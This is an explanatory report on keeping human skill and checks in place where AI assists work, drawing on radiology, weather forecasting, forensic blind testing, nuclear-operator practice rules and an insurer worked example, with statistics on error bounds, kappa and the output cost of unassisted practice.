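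A blind reader may also get less practice, even though she does the whole task. If a programme halves its readings and keeps the same staff, each radiologist reads half as many mammograms. At five detectable cancers per 1,000 women, a radiologist who goes from reading 5,000 mammograms a year to 2,500 will see 12 or 13 cancers instead of about 25. A programme could avoid this by using fewer readers, but then it would have fewer people to call on if the AI failed.

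The UK already has a way to test readers without AI. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* describes PERFORMS, a set of 60 cases that readers in the national programme assess as part of mandatory quality assurance. EDITH's researchers could compare PERFORMS results from before and after readers start using AI. The trial's information for participants (University of Warwick, 2026) lists cancers found, recalls, interval cancers, workload and the workforce's feelings about AI among the trial's measures, but does not list readers' unaided skill.

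### Weather forecasters and automated guidance

Weather forecasters have worked beside computers for much longer. In 1958, computer-generated charts began reaching forecasters at the United States' national centre early enough for them to use. From 1972, forecasters also routinely received Model Output Statistics (MOS), which turned weather models' output into local forecasts such as the chance of rain in a particular city. Some forecasters were already worried about their role by 1969, according to the preface of the National Weather Service's *The Man-Machine Mix in Applied Weather Forecasting*.

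In *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (1977), Leonard Snellman, who was head of scientific services for the National Weather Service's Western Region, warned of "meteorological cancer". This was his term for the problem that a forecaster could come to work, accept the computer's guidance, put it into words and go home without using their own knowledge. Forecasters had a reason to do this, because managers usually criticized those who departed from the guidance and were wrong, but seldom praised those who were right.

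Snellman asked whether forecasters who had merely accepted the guidance could be expected to perform well when a critical situation arose. He compared them to athletes who play in high-pressure games without ever practising. Bainbridge made much the same argument about industrial plants six years later.

Snellman's evidence that forecasts were already suffering was weak. The national centre's charts had stopped improving after 1969, and Chicago's forecasts had become slightly worse over six years before improving for two. Snellman thought forecasters might have become too impressed by the computer to add much of their own. But he acknowledged that the computer guidance had not improved much after 1966, which could also explain the national charts. He also acknowledged that the Chicago figures needed more supporting information.

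His region responded by scoring its forecasters. From December 1975, it compared each office's rain forecasts with the MOS forecasts for the same places, ranked the offices by how much they had improved on MOS, and sent out the results every week. To limit the work, it scored only two places per office.

The comparison used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Lower scores are better. If MOS gives a 40% chance of rain, the forecaster says 70% and it rains, MOS scores 0.36 and the forecaster 0.09. If it stays dry, MOS scores 0.16 and the forecaster 0.49. Over a season, a forecaster who departs from MOS without good reason will score worse than MOS, and one who copies it will show no improvement.

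Snellman reported that the region then issued its best rain forecasts ever, and that forecasters' lead over MOS in the later forecast periods was the largest so far. He credited the competition and management's attention. He reported only one winter and didn't compare the region with others that had not introduced scoring, so the weather or the improving guidance may have helped. But his explanation is plausible, because the forecasters' lead had been shrinking until then.

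In a second comparison, the result depended on the choice of score. At 16 sites between March and September 1976, forecasters correctly predicted 28% of the occasions when cloud was below 1,000 feet, and MOS predicted 11%. For visibility below three miles, the figures were about a third and 13%. The service's official scoring rated the two sets of forecasts about equal, but Snellman considered the human forecasts better because low cloud and poor visibility matter most for operations. The hit rates alone don't prove him right, since predicting low cloud more often raises the hit rate but also produces more false alarms. Still, an organization that compares people with AI on average accuracy could miss a difference in the cases that matter most.

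The scores measure how much forecasters improved on the guidance, not how well they could forecast without it. They saw MOS before making their own forecasts, so this was not strictly parallel work. A forecaster could beat MOS regularly by correcting its known local errors and still forecast poorly without it. The forecasters' lead can also shrink as guidance improves, even if their skill hasn't declined. Snellman's figures therefore provide a lot of evidence about motivation and accuracy, but very little about whether forecasters kept their unaided skill.

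He did pass on a concern about how people acquire that skill from J. S. Sawyer, who had retired from the British weather service. Sawyer wrote to him that forecasters no longer discussed the weather map together every day. They still learned the theory in training, but Sawyer wondered whether they gained the same insight into how the atmosphere works.

A weather service whose forecasters use AI models could measure their unaided skill with a small change to Snellman's method. On some shifts, forecasters would write down a probability of rain from the observations alone, then open the AI's forecast and issue a final one. The service would score all three forecasts. The first score would measure the forecasters' unaided skill, and comparing the final score with the AI's would show what they add to its forecast. They would have the results within a day or two, while a radiologist who dismisses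 an AI alarm may have to wait three years to find out whether that was correct.

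## Blind re-analysis in forensic, medical and document-review work

An insurer that can't afford a second analyst on every file could still have people redo a sample of files without seeing the answer that the AI or a colleague gave. Some of the clearest evidence on why that answer has to stay hidden comes from crime laboratories.

### What happens when the second analyst sees the answer

Three firearms examiners at Rhode Island's crime laboratory concluded that the same gun had fired two cartridge cases, although one had rounded marks and the other square ones, which ruled out a single gun. Scientific American reported that non-blind verification, in which later examiners know what the first one decided, had made the problem worse. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, argue that this practice tends to reinforce errors and should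 be abandoned.

*Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison* is the only study of verification in firearms work, and it used real cases in Europe. The two examiners disagreed about the strength of the evidence in 42.3% of comparisons when the second didn't know the first's conclusion, and in 12.5% when the second did. Knowing the conclusion reduced disagreement more when the first examiner had higher professional status. Nobody knew the true answers, so the study can't show that blind checking made the conclusions more accurate, and some of the extra disagreement was probably noise.

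Research on fingerprint examiners, in which the researchers knew the correct answers, suggests that blind checking would catch most false negatives, where an examiner wrongly decides that two prints came from different people. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* found that an independent examiner would have contradicted 81% of these errors and repeated the rest. When the original examiners saw the same prints again months later, they avoided 70% of their earlier false negatives. An organization with only one specialist could therefore still find possible errors by having her redo old cases.

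AI advice also influences experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates in view. The AI's estimate influenced the final one almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate, and its influence grew under time pressure. This is anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to a number or opinion one has already seen. The experts were more accurate overall with AI, so following it was often sensible, but wrong advice overturned initially correct estimates at a rate of about 7%.

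A check can miss an AI's error if the reviewer sees the AI's answer first, even if she weighs that answer sensibly. Suppose the true figure is 20%, the AI says 60%, and a pathologist working alone would say 20%. If she sees the AI's figure first and gives it half the weight, she will say 40%. A laboratory that investigates gaps of more than 25 points would then miss the error, but would catch it if she worked blind.

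Researchers measure this influence as the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from her first answer divided by the distance between that answer and the advice. The pathologist moved 20 of a possible 40 points, so her weight of advice is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite an average of about 0.3 across earlier research and 0.54 for general practitioners who used AI to assess cancer risk.

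### Committing to an answer first

A commit-first protocol requires people to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) lists such protocols among the ways institutions keep people involved in AI-assisted work. The German breast-screening software used this order for its safety-net alerts. A commit-first protocol is a weaker safeguard than blind re-analysis because people can still change their answer, but it works on live cases and doesn't require a second person.

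Some evidence suggests that the order matters. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of user reviews influenced people most when they came first, and people who had already read the reviews often didn't revise their opinion at all. Judging reviews is much easier than assessing an insurance claim, though. Having people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's could also make them reject good advice as well as bad.

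An organization can check for both problems because the protocol records each answer. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment comparing the US Military Academy with the general public, participants classified an aircraft, saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and then confirmed or revised their answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses people's answers before and after advice to calculate how often they keep a correct answer when the AI is wrong. If an analyst is initially right in 20 such cases and keeps her answer in 12, her score is 60%.

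### Secret test cases in Houston

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which mainly serves the city's police, began slipping test cases into its analysts' normal work in September 2015. The laboratory invents most of these cases and knows the answers in advance, so they aren't re-analyses, but they show how hard it is to hide a check from specialists.

*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how staff in a quality division, separate from the analysts, submit test cases disguised as real ones. The staff take a case number from the police records system and a name from a website that generates fake ones. For a drink-driving case, they put blood with a known alcohol concentration into a standard collection kit and fill in the officer's form. For fingerprints, they use prints from colleagues, which the local database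 holds under false names. They take the evidence to the police property room and request an analysis in the name of a real officer, who has agreed to this and is told about the test in case an analyst calls with a question.

By the end of 2018, the division had submitted 973 cases and analysts had finished 901. The analysts knew about 40 of these, which were blind verifications. They recognized 51 of the other 861 as tests, or about 6%, and 31 of those were in the drugs section. The clues included handwriting on some forms that was too neat for a police officer and fingerprints on a crowbar where nobody would normally hold it. One examiner correctly guessed that a gun was a test because it "smelled familiar," although she had never examined it before. Analysts get a gift card for spotting a test, which encourages them to report suspicions, and pay a dollar for wrongly suspecting a real case.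 The laboratory uses their explanations of what gave a test away to make later tests more realistic.

Hundl and colleagues rated all 901 completed cases as satisfactory. They attribute the unexpected results to mistakes in preparing the tests. In one test, the quality staff had contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both drugs. The tests did expose two weaknesses in procedure. An analyst extracted only parts of some text messages from a phone, and in another case a supervisor and an analyst overlooked a ticked box requesting fingerprint work. The laboratory rewrote its instructions for extracting phone data and added a third check for the box.

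The perfect record depends partly on the laboratory accepting "inconclusive" as a correct response when the evidence is poor. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 test cases completed by June 2021. The examiners never matched items from different guns or ruled out a match between items from the same gun, but they called 225 of the 529 comparisons with a known answer (42.5%) inconclusive. The published figure of 40.3% seems to include 29 items that weren't suitable for comparison. When the items came from different guns, 74% of the answers were inconclusive. The laboratory had deliberately included difficult evidence, so a high rate isn't necessarily a sign of weak examiners. Two examiners also had to agree on every conclusion, so the results are weak evidence of any one person's skill.

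In *Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing*, Gardner, Neuman and Kelley (2021) examined 376 fingerprints from the laboratory's blind cases. They found no false positives, but other errors were more common. When the right person was in the database, only 41.7% of searches returned a candidate list that included them. Some of those failures must be due to the search software or the quality of the prints.

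Examiners may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) describes a 2025 reanalysis of the Houston firearms data, in which examiners who realized they had a test case were 43.5% more likely to call it inconclusive. The laboratory has only a few examiners, other researchers dispute the analysis, and the journal is investigating the paper. If the effect is real, an announced test could give a misleading picture of how people handle ordinary cases.

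Houston's firearms section also does blind re-analysis. A second examiner studies the same evidence without seeing the first examiner's notes or conclusions, and a manager compares the results. In eight of the first 40 blind verifications, the two examiners reached different conclusions. They agreed after discussion each time, though this doesn't prove that the agreed conclusions were correct.

Hundl and colleagues estimate that the programme needs at least two full-time staff. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* reports that Houston set it up without a substantial budget increase, but that small laboratories would find it hard to copy. The programme continues on a smaller scale. In 2018 the sections' goals added up to about 71 submissions a month, or roughly 5% of casework. According to the Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting*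 (2026), the goal for 2025 was about 29 a month, and the laboratory slightly exceeded it.

### Rechecking one negative smear in ten

US federal rules require laboratories to recheck at least 10% of the cervical smears that their screeners have called negative. A supervisor or suitably experienced screener does the recheck before the laboratory reports the results. The sample must include slides from higher-risk patients where possible, and the original screeners shouldn't know which slides the laboratory will choose.

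This stops screeners from taking extra care with the slides that someone will recheck. But it doesn't hide their answer from the person rechecking, who knows that every slide in the pile was called negative. Mixing in some slides that screeners had called abnormal would fix this.

A 10% sample also can't catch many errors. Suppose a laboratory calls 20,000 smears negative in a year and 400 of them are abnormal. A random 10% would contain about 40 of the abnormal smears. If the second reader spots 80% of those, the laboratory corrects about 32 results and sends out about 368 wrong ones. Including more high-risk patients should catch more errors, but the sample is more useful for estimating how often screeners miss abnormal smears than for protecting individual patients.

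### Documents that software has set aside

Lawyers face a similar problem when they have to find every relevant document among a million emails and files. Software ranks the documents, and lawyers read only those above a cut-off. In an elusion test, they check the software by reading a random sample of the documents below the cut-off.

Even a low percentage of relevant documents in the sample can mean that the lawyers missed many. If the software sets aside 900,000 documents and 1% of the sample is relevant, the lawyers have probably missed about 9,000 relevant documents. If they found 21,000 above the cut-off, they have found only 70% of the total. The sample should also be blind, because a lawyer who knows that the software rejected every document in it will expect to find nothing. The organizer should therefore remove the scores and mix in documents from above the cut-off.

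Researchers who combine evidence from many studies face a harder version of this problem because relevant studies are rare. Suppose software sets aside 8,000 of 10,000 abstracts, and a person checks 300 of those 8,000 and finds nothing relevant. Up to about 1% of the 8,000 could still be relevant, or some 80 studies, which might be as many as the review has found. To be 95% sure that fewer than five relevant studies remain, the person would have to check about 3,600 abstracts. A small sample can show that software isn't discarding large amounts of relevant material, but it can't show that a review is complete.

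### Running it in an ordinary office

The insurer from earlier could use blind re-analysis by redoing eight of the 400 claim files it closes each week. After the original analysts have signed the files, someone outside the team should draw the eight at random so that nobody can pick easy ones.

The organizer then removes everything that could reveal the AI's answer, including the draft, the AI's summary of the medical notes, any highlighting, the letter to the customer and the record of payment. The summary is easy to overlook, but if it left out that a house had been empty for 75 days, an analyst who relies on it will make the same mistake as the AI.

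Each file goes to a randomly chosen analyst other than the one who signed it. If all her other files come with drafts, she will know this one is a check, so the insurer could send some new files without drafts too. She records the decision, the amount and the main reason in the same format as the original.

The insurer should decide beforehand what counts as a disagreement, such as a different decision or amounts more than 5% apart. A third person then settles the disagreements without knowing which answer came from the AI. The Stockholm radiologists knew which answer was the AI's, and may have dismissed it too readily as a result. The third person should also review some of the files where both answers agree, because an analyst working blind can still make the same error as the AI.

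### What 300 files without an error prove

Suppose the insurer redoes 300 files and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of drawing 300 correct files is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.99%. The insurer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. When no errors are found, dividing three by the number of files gives nearly the same limit. If the insurer finds one error in the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

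At eight files a week, this takes about nine months, and if the insurer updates its AI in the meantime, the result covers a mixture of versions. An error rate just under 1% would still mean up to about 200 wrong files a year. The 1% limit holds only if the checkers catch every error. If they catch 81%, the share of false negatives that the fingerprint examiners would have caught, the limit rises to 1.2%.

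In Houston, none of the 51 firearms test cases had an unsatisfactory result. By the same arithmetic, the true rate of unsatisfactory work on such cases could still be as high as 5.7%.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Two people who approve nearly every claim will agree most of the time even if neither reads the files. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by taking the observed rate of agreement minus the rate expected by chance, and dividing the result by one minus the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

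Here is how the AI and the analysts working blind might decide 100 claims:

| | Analyst pays | Analyst refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pays | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| AI refuses | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The AI and the analysts agree on 86 of the 100 claims. By chance, both would pay 75.6% of the time (0.90 × 0.84) and both would refuse 1.6% of the time (0.10 × 0.16), for an expected agreement of 77.2%. Kappa is (0.86 − 0.772) ÷ (1 − 0.772), or about 0.39. If each had paid half the claims, the same 86% agreement would give a kappa of 0.72.

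Kappa doesn't show whether the AI or the analysts are right. The AI may have paid ten claims that it should have refused, or the analysts may have forgotten how to read the policy. Having two analysts redo some of the same files blind would help. If their kappa with each other is also about 0.4, the cases are probably hard to judge or the rules unclear, and the insurer shouldn't blame all the disagreement on the AI.

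### Whether a sample gives people enough practice

An analyst who does one blind file a week does about 50 a year, compared with the roughly 2,600 assessments each analyst wrote a year before the AI arrived. If a fifth of files are difficult, a random sample would give each analyst only about ten difficult ones a year.

The insurer could improve this without adding work by drawing half the sample from difficult files. Each analyst would then redo about 26 difficult files a year. To estimate the overall error rate, the insurer would calculate separate rates for easy and difficult files and weight them by 80% and 20%. It should also give some of the files to junior staff. Under the cervical rule, supervisors and experienced screeners do the rechecking, which makes sense for catching errors but gives the practice to people who probably need it least. A junior analyst's blind answer is a weaker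 check on the AI, so an experienced colleague would have to review it.

Even 26 files a year is probably too few to keep an analyst's skills up, so a commit-first protocol looks more promising for practice. Each analyst would read the original file and write down whether to pay and why before opening the AI's draft, which would give her about 50 unaided decisions a week. She still wouldn't get practice at writing the assessment. Analysts in a hurry may also just write "pay", which will usually be right, so the manager should score their first answers separately on the claims that the insurer ought to refuse.

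## Minimum unassisted practice and staff rotation

An insurer that wants its analysts to keep the ability to write a whole assessment could require each of them to do a set amount of unassisted work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had a minimum-practice rule for the people who run reactors since 1987.

### The rule for reactor operators

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions of licenses*, a licensed operator at a power reactor must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter. An operator who falls short can't return to the job until the plant certifies that she is still qualified and has done 40 hours of shift work under a qualified operator's direction. Those hours must include a full tour of the plant and all required shift handovers.

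The shifts keep operators familiar with how the plant currently runs, but a reactor that runs smoothly gives them no practice at handling emergencies. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Operators' Licenses* therefore also requires continuous training, which includes practising 27 listed operations and faults where the plant's design allows. Operators practise 12 of them, including startup, shutdown and loss of coolant, every year and the other 15 every two years. They can use a simulator for anything they can't do at the plant. The NRC may approve a plant's own programme in place of the list.

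An annual operating test checks whether the practice has worked. Each operator must perform a sample of the actions the job requires, and the plant must provide faster retraining for anyone whose results clearly show a need. The 40 supervised hours help someone who has been away catch up on changes to equipment and procedures while a colleague is there to step in.

A shift counts toward the minimum even if automatic systems control the reactor throughout. The training list covers manual control, including running the steam generators by hand and responding to a failed automatic control system. If an insurer copied only the shift minimum, an analyst could meet it by approving AI drafts all quarter, so the insurer would need to specify that the hours be unassisted.

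The NRC is revising its rules for operators, according to *The Future of Operator Licensing* (NRC, 2026). In September 2026 it proposed more flexibility in licensing control-room staff as part of a wider overhaul. gHale's summary, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026), does not mention the shift minimum.

### The same minimum for a claims analyst

An analyst who works 40 hours a week works 520 hours a quarter. The reactor minimum is 56 or 60 of those hours, about 11% of her time, or roughly four and a half hours a week. Before the AI arrived, each analyst closed 50 files a week. At that rate, she would assess 70 to 75 files a quarter without AI. If the files were chosen at random, about 15 would be difficult.

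There is no particular reason to think that 11% is right for insurance. The regulation gives no reason for requiring seven shifts, and it requires far less at non-power reactors, such as research reactors. Operators there need only four hours a quarter, less than 1% of a full-time job, and six supervised hours to return after a lapse. An insurer could similarly set a higher minimum for serious injury claims than for cracked windscreens.

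Counting by calendar quarter also allows long gaps. An operator could work seven shifts in the first week of January and the next seven in the last week of June, and meet the minimum in both quarters despite a gap of more than five months. The US rule on airline pilots' landings avoids this by counting landings in the previous 90 days. A weekly or monthly minimum would probably suit analysts better, because their kind of skill fades relatively fast.

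The insurer would also have to decide what happens to an analyst who does not meet the minimum. Stopping her from working altogether, as the reactor rule does, would be excessive if she can still review drafts well. The insurer could instead stop relying on her for difficult claims and outages until she has spent a week working by hand beside a qualified colleague. But if all eight analysts lapse in the same quarter, nobody will be qualified to supervise their return.

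### What should count as an unassisted shift

A reactor operator gets credit for a shift only if she fills a post that requires a licensed person, carries out its duties and is responsible for them, so a shift spent watching colleagues doesn't count.

For an analyst, the equivalent would be to work through a live claim from the original documents and sign the decision. She could use the policy database and a spreadsheet, but no AI draft, summary or highlighting. Correcting an AI draft or attending a training session wouldn't count. By this standard, the Indian bank's monthly AI-free sessions would count for little or nothing, while the baseline analyses by Shell's junior staff would come much closer to qualifying.

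Senior reactor operators get credit for practising a procedure when they direct someone else to carry it out, which makes sense because directing is their job. A claims manager who would have to write assessments during an outage should write some herself, since supervising a morning of work without AI won't give her that practice.

Even a well-run unassisted shift may not include rare cases. Suppose one claim in 100 depends on whether a house was empty. An analyst who assesses 75 random files in a quarter has a 47% chance (0.99⁷⁵) of seeing no such claim. The insurer could keep its own version of the reactor list, with entries such as empty houses, two policies that cover the same loss, and medical records that contradict the claimant. If a listed type hasn't come up by the end of the period, the analyst could work through a finished file of that type with the answer removed.

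Gan and Gan allow for this kind of substitution, because keeping a skill doesn't require keeping every task through which people learned it. They cite medical education research in which simulation with deliberate practice worked better than traditional clinical training for specific skills. But they point out that exercises may not cover the range of cases people meet in routine work, so an organization has to check coverage for each task.

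### Proposals for doctors

*Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), written by eye doctors and Lufthansa flight-safety staff, recommends that hospitals consider "minimum unaided practice" and "manual proficiency quotas". A doctor's results on cases handled without AI would provide a baseline for detecting later changes in both the doctor and the AI. The paper also notes that, outside surgery, few doctors have their performance measured regularly once they pass their specialist exams. One exception is the UK's diabetic eye-screening programme, which regularly tests the people who grade its images.

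Ong and colleagues don't propose a number of hours or cases. Ophthalmology Times' *Using medical AI as ‘autopilot’ risks deskilling of clinicians* (2026) made their suggestion sound firmer by reporting that institutions should set minimum requirements, just as pilots "have to maintain manual flying skills". Ong and colleagues say only that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand on routine flights, for example in good weather or when they have little else to do.

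Practising in good weather is safer, but it leaves out the conditions in which pilots need the skill most. A doctor who turns off the AI only on quiet afternoons similarly misses practice under pressure. Another of the paper's suggestions, unannounced "surprise breaks" from AI, would help because doctors couldn't save difficult cases for when the AI returned. But a surprise break could leave a patient with a doctor who can't manage alone, so a colleague should check the decisions until the hospital knows how its doctors perform without AI.

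### Competence before access to AI

Ong and colleagues also suggest that hospitals might restrict trainees' access to AI until they have basic clinical competence. The Brooklyn Hospital Center in New York already has a similar rule. According to DistilINFO's *Hospitals Fight AI Over-Reliance With Foundational Skills Rule*, its chief medical and information officer, Sam Amirfar, requires both new hires and experienced clinicians to be able to do a task themselves before they use AI for it. Amirfar compares this to his children learning multiplication before they use a calculator.

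The report doesn't explain how the hospital checks this, and it equates understanding a task with being able to do it. A doctor may understand how to search a patient's chart for secondary diagnoses, one of the hospital's uses of AI, and still miss half of them. Taken literally, the rule would also prohibit AI for tasks that nobody can do well by hand, such as comparing a new insurance claim with millions of old ones.

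A condition like Brooklyn's mainly protects against never-skilling. If the hospital checks only once, an experienced doctor can pass on the first day and then lose the skill over the next two years. Under a minimum-practice rule, a few hours a week may maintain a skill but are unlikely to teach it to a beginner. An organization worried about both problems needs both rules.

Neither Ong and colleagues nor the Brooklyn report specifies how many cases someone must complete before using AI. The reactor rules do set a minimum for new operators. Before getting a licence, an applicant must carry out at least five significant operations that change the reactor's power or the rate of its nuclear reaction, at the plant or on a suitable simulator. The applicant must also pass a written exam and an operating test, which show whether they learned enough from that experience.

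An insurer could likewise require recruits to assess 200 files by hand, including 40 difficult ones, and then pass a test on 20 new files. Recruits working at half an experienced analyst's speed would take eight weeks to assess the 200 files. These numbers are illustrative, and some recruits would need more practice than others, so access to the AI should depend on passing the test.

It is less clear that the insurer should ban AI entirely during those weeks, since some developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment learned well with an assistant. Asking a tool about policy wording may do recruits little harm, but having it write the assessment would remove the practice they need.

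Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals are adopting safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement. Dyrda (2026) reports in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* that Banner Health, a US hospital system, applies a "scrutiny framework" to every AI tool before it reaches trainees. This could keep unsuitable tools away from trainees, but the hospital would still have to test whether trainees can work without the approved ones.

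### Rotation, specialists or practice for everyone

Suppose the insurer sets aside 520 hours a quarter for unassisted work, the equivalent of one full-time analyst. It could divide the hours equally among the eight analysts, with each working without AI for five hours a week. It could create one unassisted post and have the analysts take turns in it. Or it could give all the hours to two specialists, who would each spend half their time working without AI.

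| | If someone is absent | If someone leaves | New staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice for everyone | Seven others have practised recently | The team loses an eighth of its practised staff | Five hours a week is very little for learning |
| Rotation | Others can cover, but some may be months out of practice | The team loses an eighth, and turns come round sooner | A long first turn can serve as training |
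| Two specialists | One person is left | The team loses half its practised staff | Recruits learn only if they work with the specialists |

The length of each turn in a rotation matters a great deal. If every analyst has a turn each quarter, each spends about eight working days in the unassisted post and then 11 weeks away from it. If each turn lasts a whole quarter, an analyst gets much more practice at once but waits 21 months for the next turn, which may be long enough to lose much of the benefit.

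Two specialists would each get four times as much practice as analysts who share the hours equally. This is a major advantage if five hours a week is too little to maintain skill, because with equal shares all eight of the insurer's analysts would get worse. The specialists could also do the blind re-analysis.

But two specialists can't replace the whole team during an outage. At 50 claims each, they would finish 100 of the week's 400. About 80 of the 400 are difficult, and the specialists might finish those if difficult claims took no longer than average, which is unlikely. If each specialist is away on 10% of working days, independently of the other, at least one will be away on 19% of days.

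Replacing a specialist also takes time. Gan and Gan calculate how large a reserve of skill an organization needs to cover that delay. In their example, the organization loses 10% of its reserve each period, and new training takes four periods to have an effect. The reserve shrinks three times before the training helps, so it must start at 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.37, times the amount needed. If training takes a year and the insurer loses 10% of its reserve each quarter, it would need slightly more than four capable analysts today to be sure of still having three.

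The reserve also has to include people for each role. Gan and Gan report that submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rose by 59.8% between 2024 and 2025, while its list of reviewers more than doubled. The number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help make decisions, rose by only 31.9%, so each had more papers to handle. An insurer could similarly have enough people to write assessments by hand but nobody able to settle a disputed one.

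New staff are the hardest to give enough unassisted practice. A recruit who works without AI for five hours a week needs two years to get the 520 hours of practice that recruits used to get in their first three months. It seems better to use the unassisted post to train recruits first, beside an experienced analyst. Once they pass the test, they could join everyone else in a smaller weekly minimum. This would take more than 520 hours in any quarter when the insurer hires someone, but experienced staff would avoid long gaps in practice, and the insurer would avoid having a team of recruits who have never done the job without AI.

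The available evidence does little to show which arrangement is best. The Yokohama doctors had AI in half the examination rooms, an arrangement close to unassisted practice for everyone. They kept their skill, but the study didn't compare this arrangement with rotation or a specialist team.

### Hours that provide little practice

An analyst can meet any of these minimums without practising much. She might choose simple claims, copy the reasoning from old letters that the AI wrote, or consult a chatbot on her phone. These shortcuts become more tempting the more she stands to lose by missing the minimum. Even an honest analyst may repeat the same mistake in 75 files if nobody tells her about it.

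Some counting is still necessary. Gan and Gan cite a 2016 audit which found that the US aviation regulator had encouraged pilots to fly manually but was poorly placed to determine how often they did. The insurer could count something more useful than hours, such as 15 difficult files a quarter that someone else chooses and marks. The analyst should get the marks back while she still remembers why she made each decision.

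The marks would also let the insurer adjust the minimum for each person. An analyst whose unassisted decisions stay good for a year might need fewer files, while one whose decisions get worse might need more or a different kind of practice. The reactor rule does part of this by giving struggling operators faster retraining, but it doesn't reduce the number of shifts for those who do well.

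## What unassisted work costs and how much is enough

An insurer will want to know what unassisted work costs before it sets a minimum amount. The largest cost is usually the work that analysts don't finish while the AI is off.

### The output an employer gives up

Suppose AI multiplies an analyst's output by s, so that she closes s files with it in the time one file takes by hand. If she spends a share f of her time unassisted, her output falls from s to (1 − f)s + f. The difference is f(s − 1), and dividing it by s gives the share of output lost:

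f(1 − 1/s)

If she spends 10% of her time working without AI (f = 10%), the loss is 5% when AI doubles her output and 9% when AI multiplies it by ten. The loss can't exceed 10%, because she still works with AI the other 90% of the time.

Published experiments mostly found smaller speed-ups. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) lists average gains of 14% for customer-support agents and 55% in programmers' code output. With those gains, working unassisted 10% of the time reduces output by between 1.2% and 3.5%. But the experiments used tools from 2023 and 2024, so the loss is probably larger today. The METR developer who held back 20-hour tasks that AI could do in two had an s of ten, but only for the kind of task where AI helps most.

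An employer that relies on its staff's estimates may overestimate s, and therefore the cost of practice. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), a large behavioural study, found that tasks can feel shorter with AI because they take less effort.

The formula applies to a share of her time. A rule that covers the same share of her files can reduce her output far more. If a file takes an hour by hand and six minutes with AI, ten files take one hour with AI. Doing one of the ten by hand raises the total to 1.9 hours and cuts her output by 47%. A fixed number of hours or files per quarter keeps the time spent on unassisted work predictable, but a fixed percentage of files takes up a larger share of her time whenever the AI gets faster.

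This assumes that another file is always waiting. If AI has doubled the speed of eight analysts who still receive only 400 files a week, they have free time and can practise without delaying anyone. The cost to the insurer is then the salaries of staff it could otherwise have cut.

### When the AI keeps working

In parallel human work on a live claim, the analyst's own assessment still closes the file, so the loss is f(1 − 1/s) plus the time someone spends comparing the two answers. In blind re-analysis, the file is already closed, so her work adds nothing to the number of files closed and the insurer loses the whole of f, or 10% in this example. That is twice the loss from an AI-off drill of the same length when s is 2, but only slightly more when s is 10. Re-analysis gives the insurer a check on the AI, but hiring people to make up the lost output would take about 11% more staff.

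Agents that keep running while the worker practises can reduce the loss of output. If they complete a fraction a of her usual output without her, the loss becomes f(1 − 1/s − a). With s = 10 and a = 0.5, spending 10% of her time unassisted reduces output by 4% instead of 9%.

That saving is real only if the agents' work is finished. If their drafts wait until Monday for her review, and her reviewing already limited the team's output, then *a* is zero and the original formula applies. A developer might do better to start one long job before her unassisted day, as long as someone else can stop it if it goes wrong.

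### A simulation of mandatory practice

How much skill does this lost output buy? Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, tried to answer with a simulation. They describe each person by two numbers between 0 and 1: capability, H, and the share of tasks delegated to AI, D. Capability changes according to this equation:

change in H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first half is learning. People learn only from work they don't delegate. They learn faster the more skill they already have, but slow down as they approach mastery. Setting ε at 0.01 lets someone with no skill relearn very slowly. The second half is forgetting, which grows with delegation.

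People delegate more when the AI's capability, K, exceeds their own and when their colleagues delegate more. A person who loses skill therefore has more reason to delegate, and so loses more skill.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, with K at 0.9. Everyone began with a capability of about 0.8 and delegated about 10% of tasks. The AI failed in 5% of steps, even without a practice rule. Average capability ended at 0.159 with no required practice. It ended at 0.218 with 10% required practice (37% above that baseline), 0.305 with 20% (92% above), 0.418 with 30% (163% above) and 0.528 with 40% (232% above). These figures come from a model and were not observed in real workers.

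The percentages make the results seem better than they are because the baseline is so low. By Park and colleagues' own figures, people still lose more than 60% of their initial capability with 20% practice, which contradicts their claim that this amount preserves most human capability. Only 40% practice keeps people above 0.5, the level Park and colleagues treat as resilient.

They also say the returns to practice increase with each additional 10%. The successive gains are 0.059, 0.087, 0.113 and 0.110, so the increase stops at the last step. Capability can't exceed 1, so the gains have to shrink eventually.

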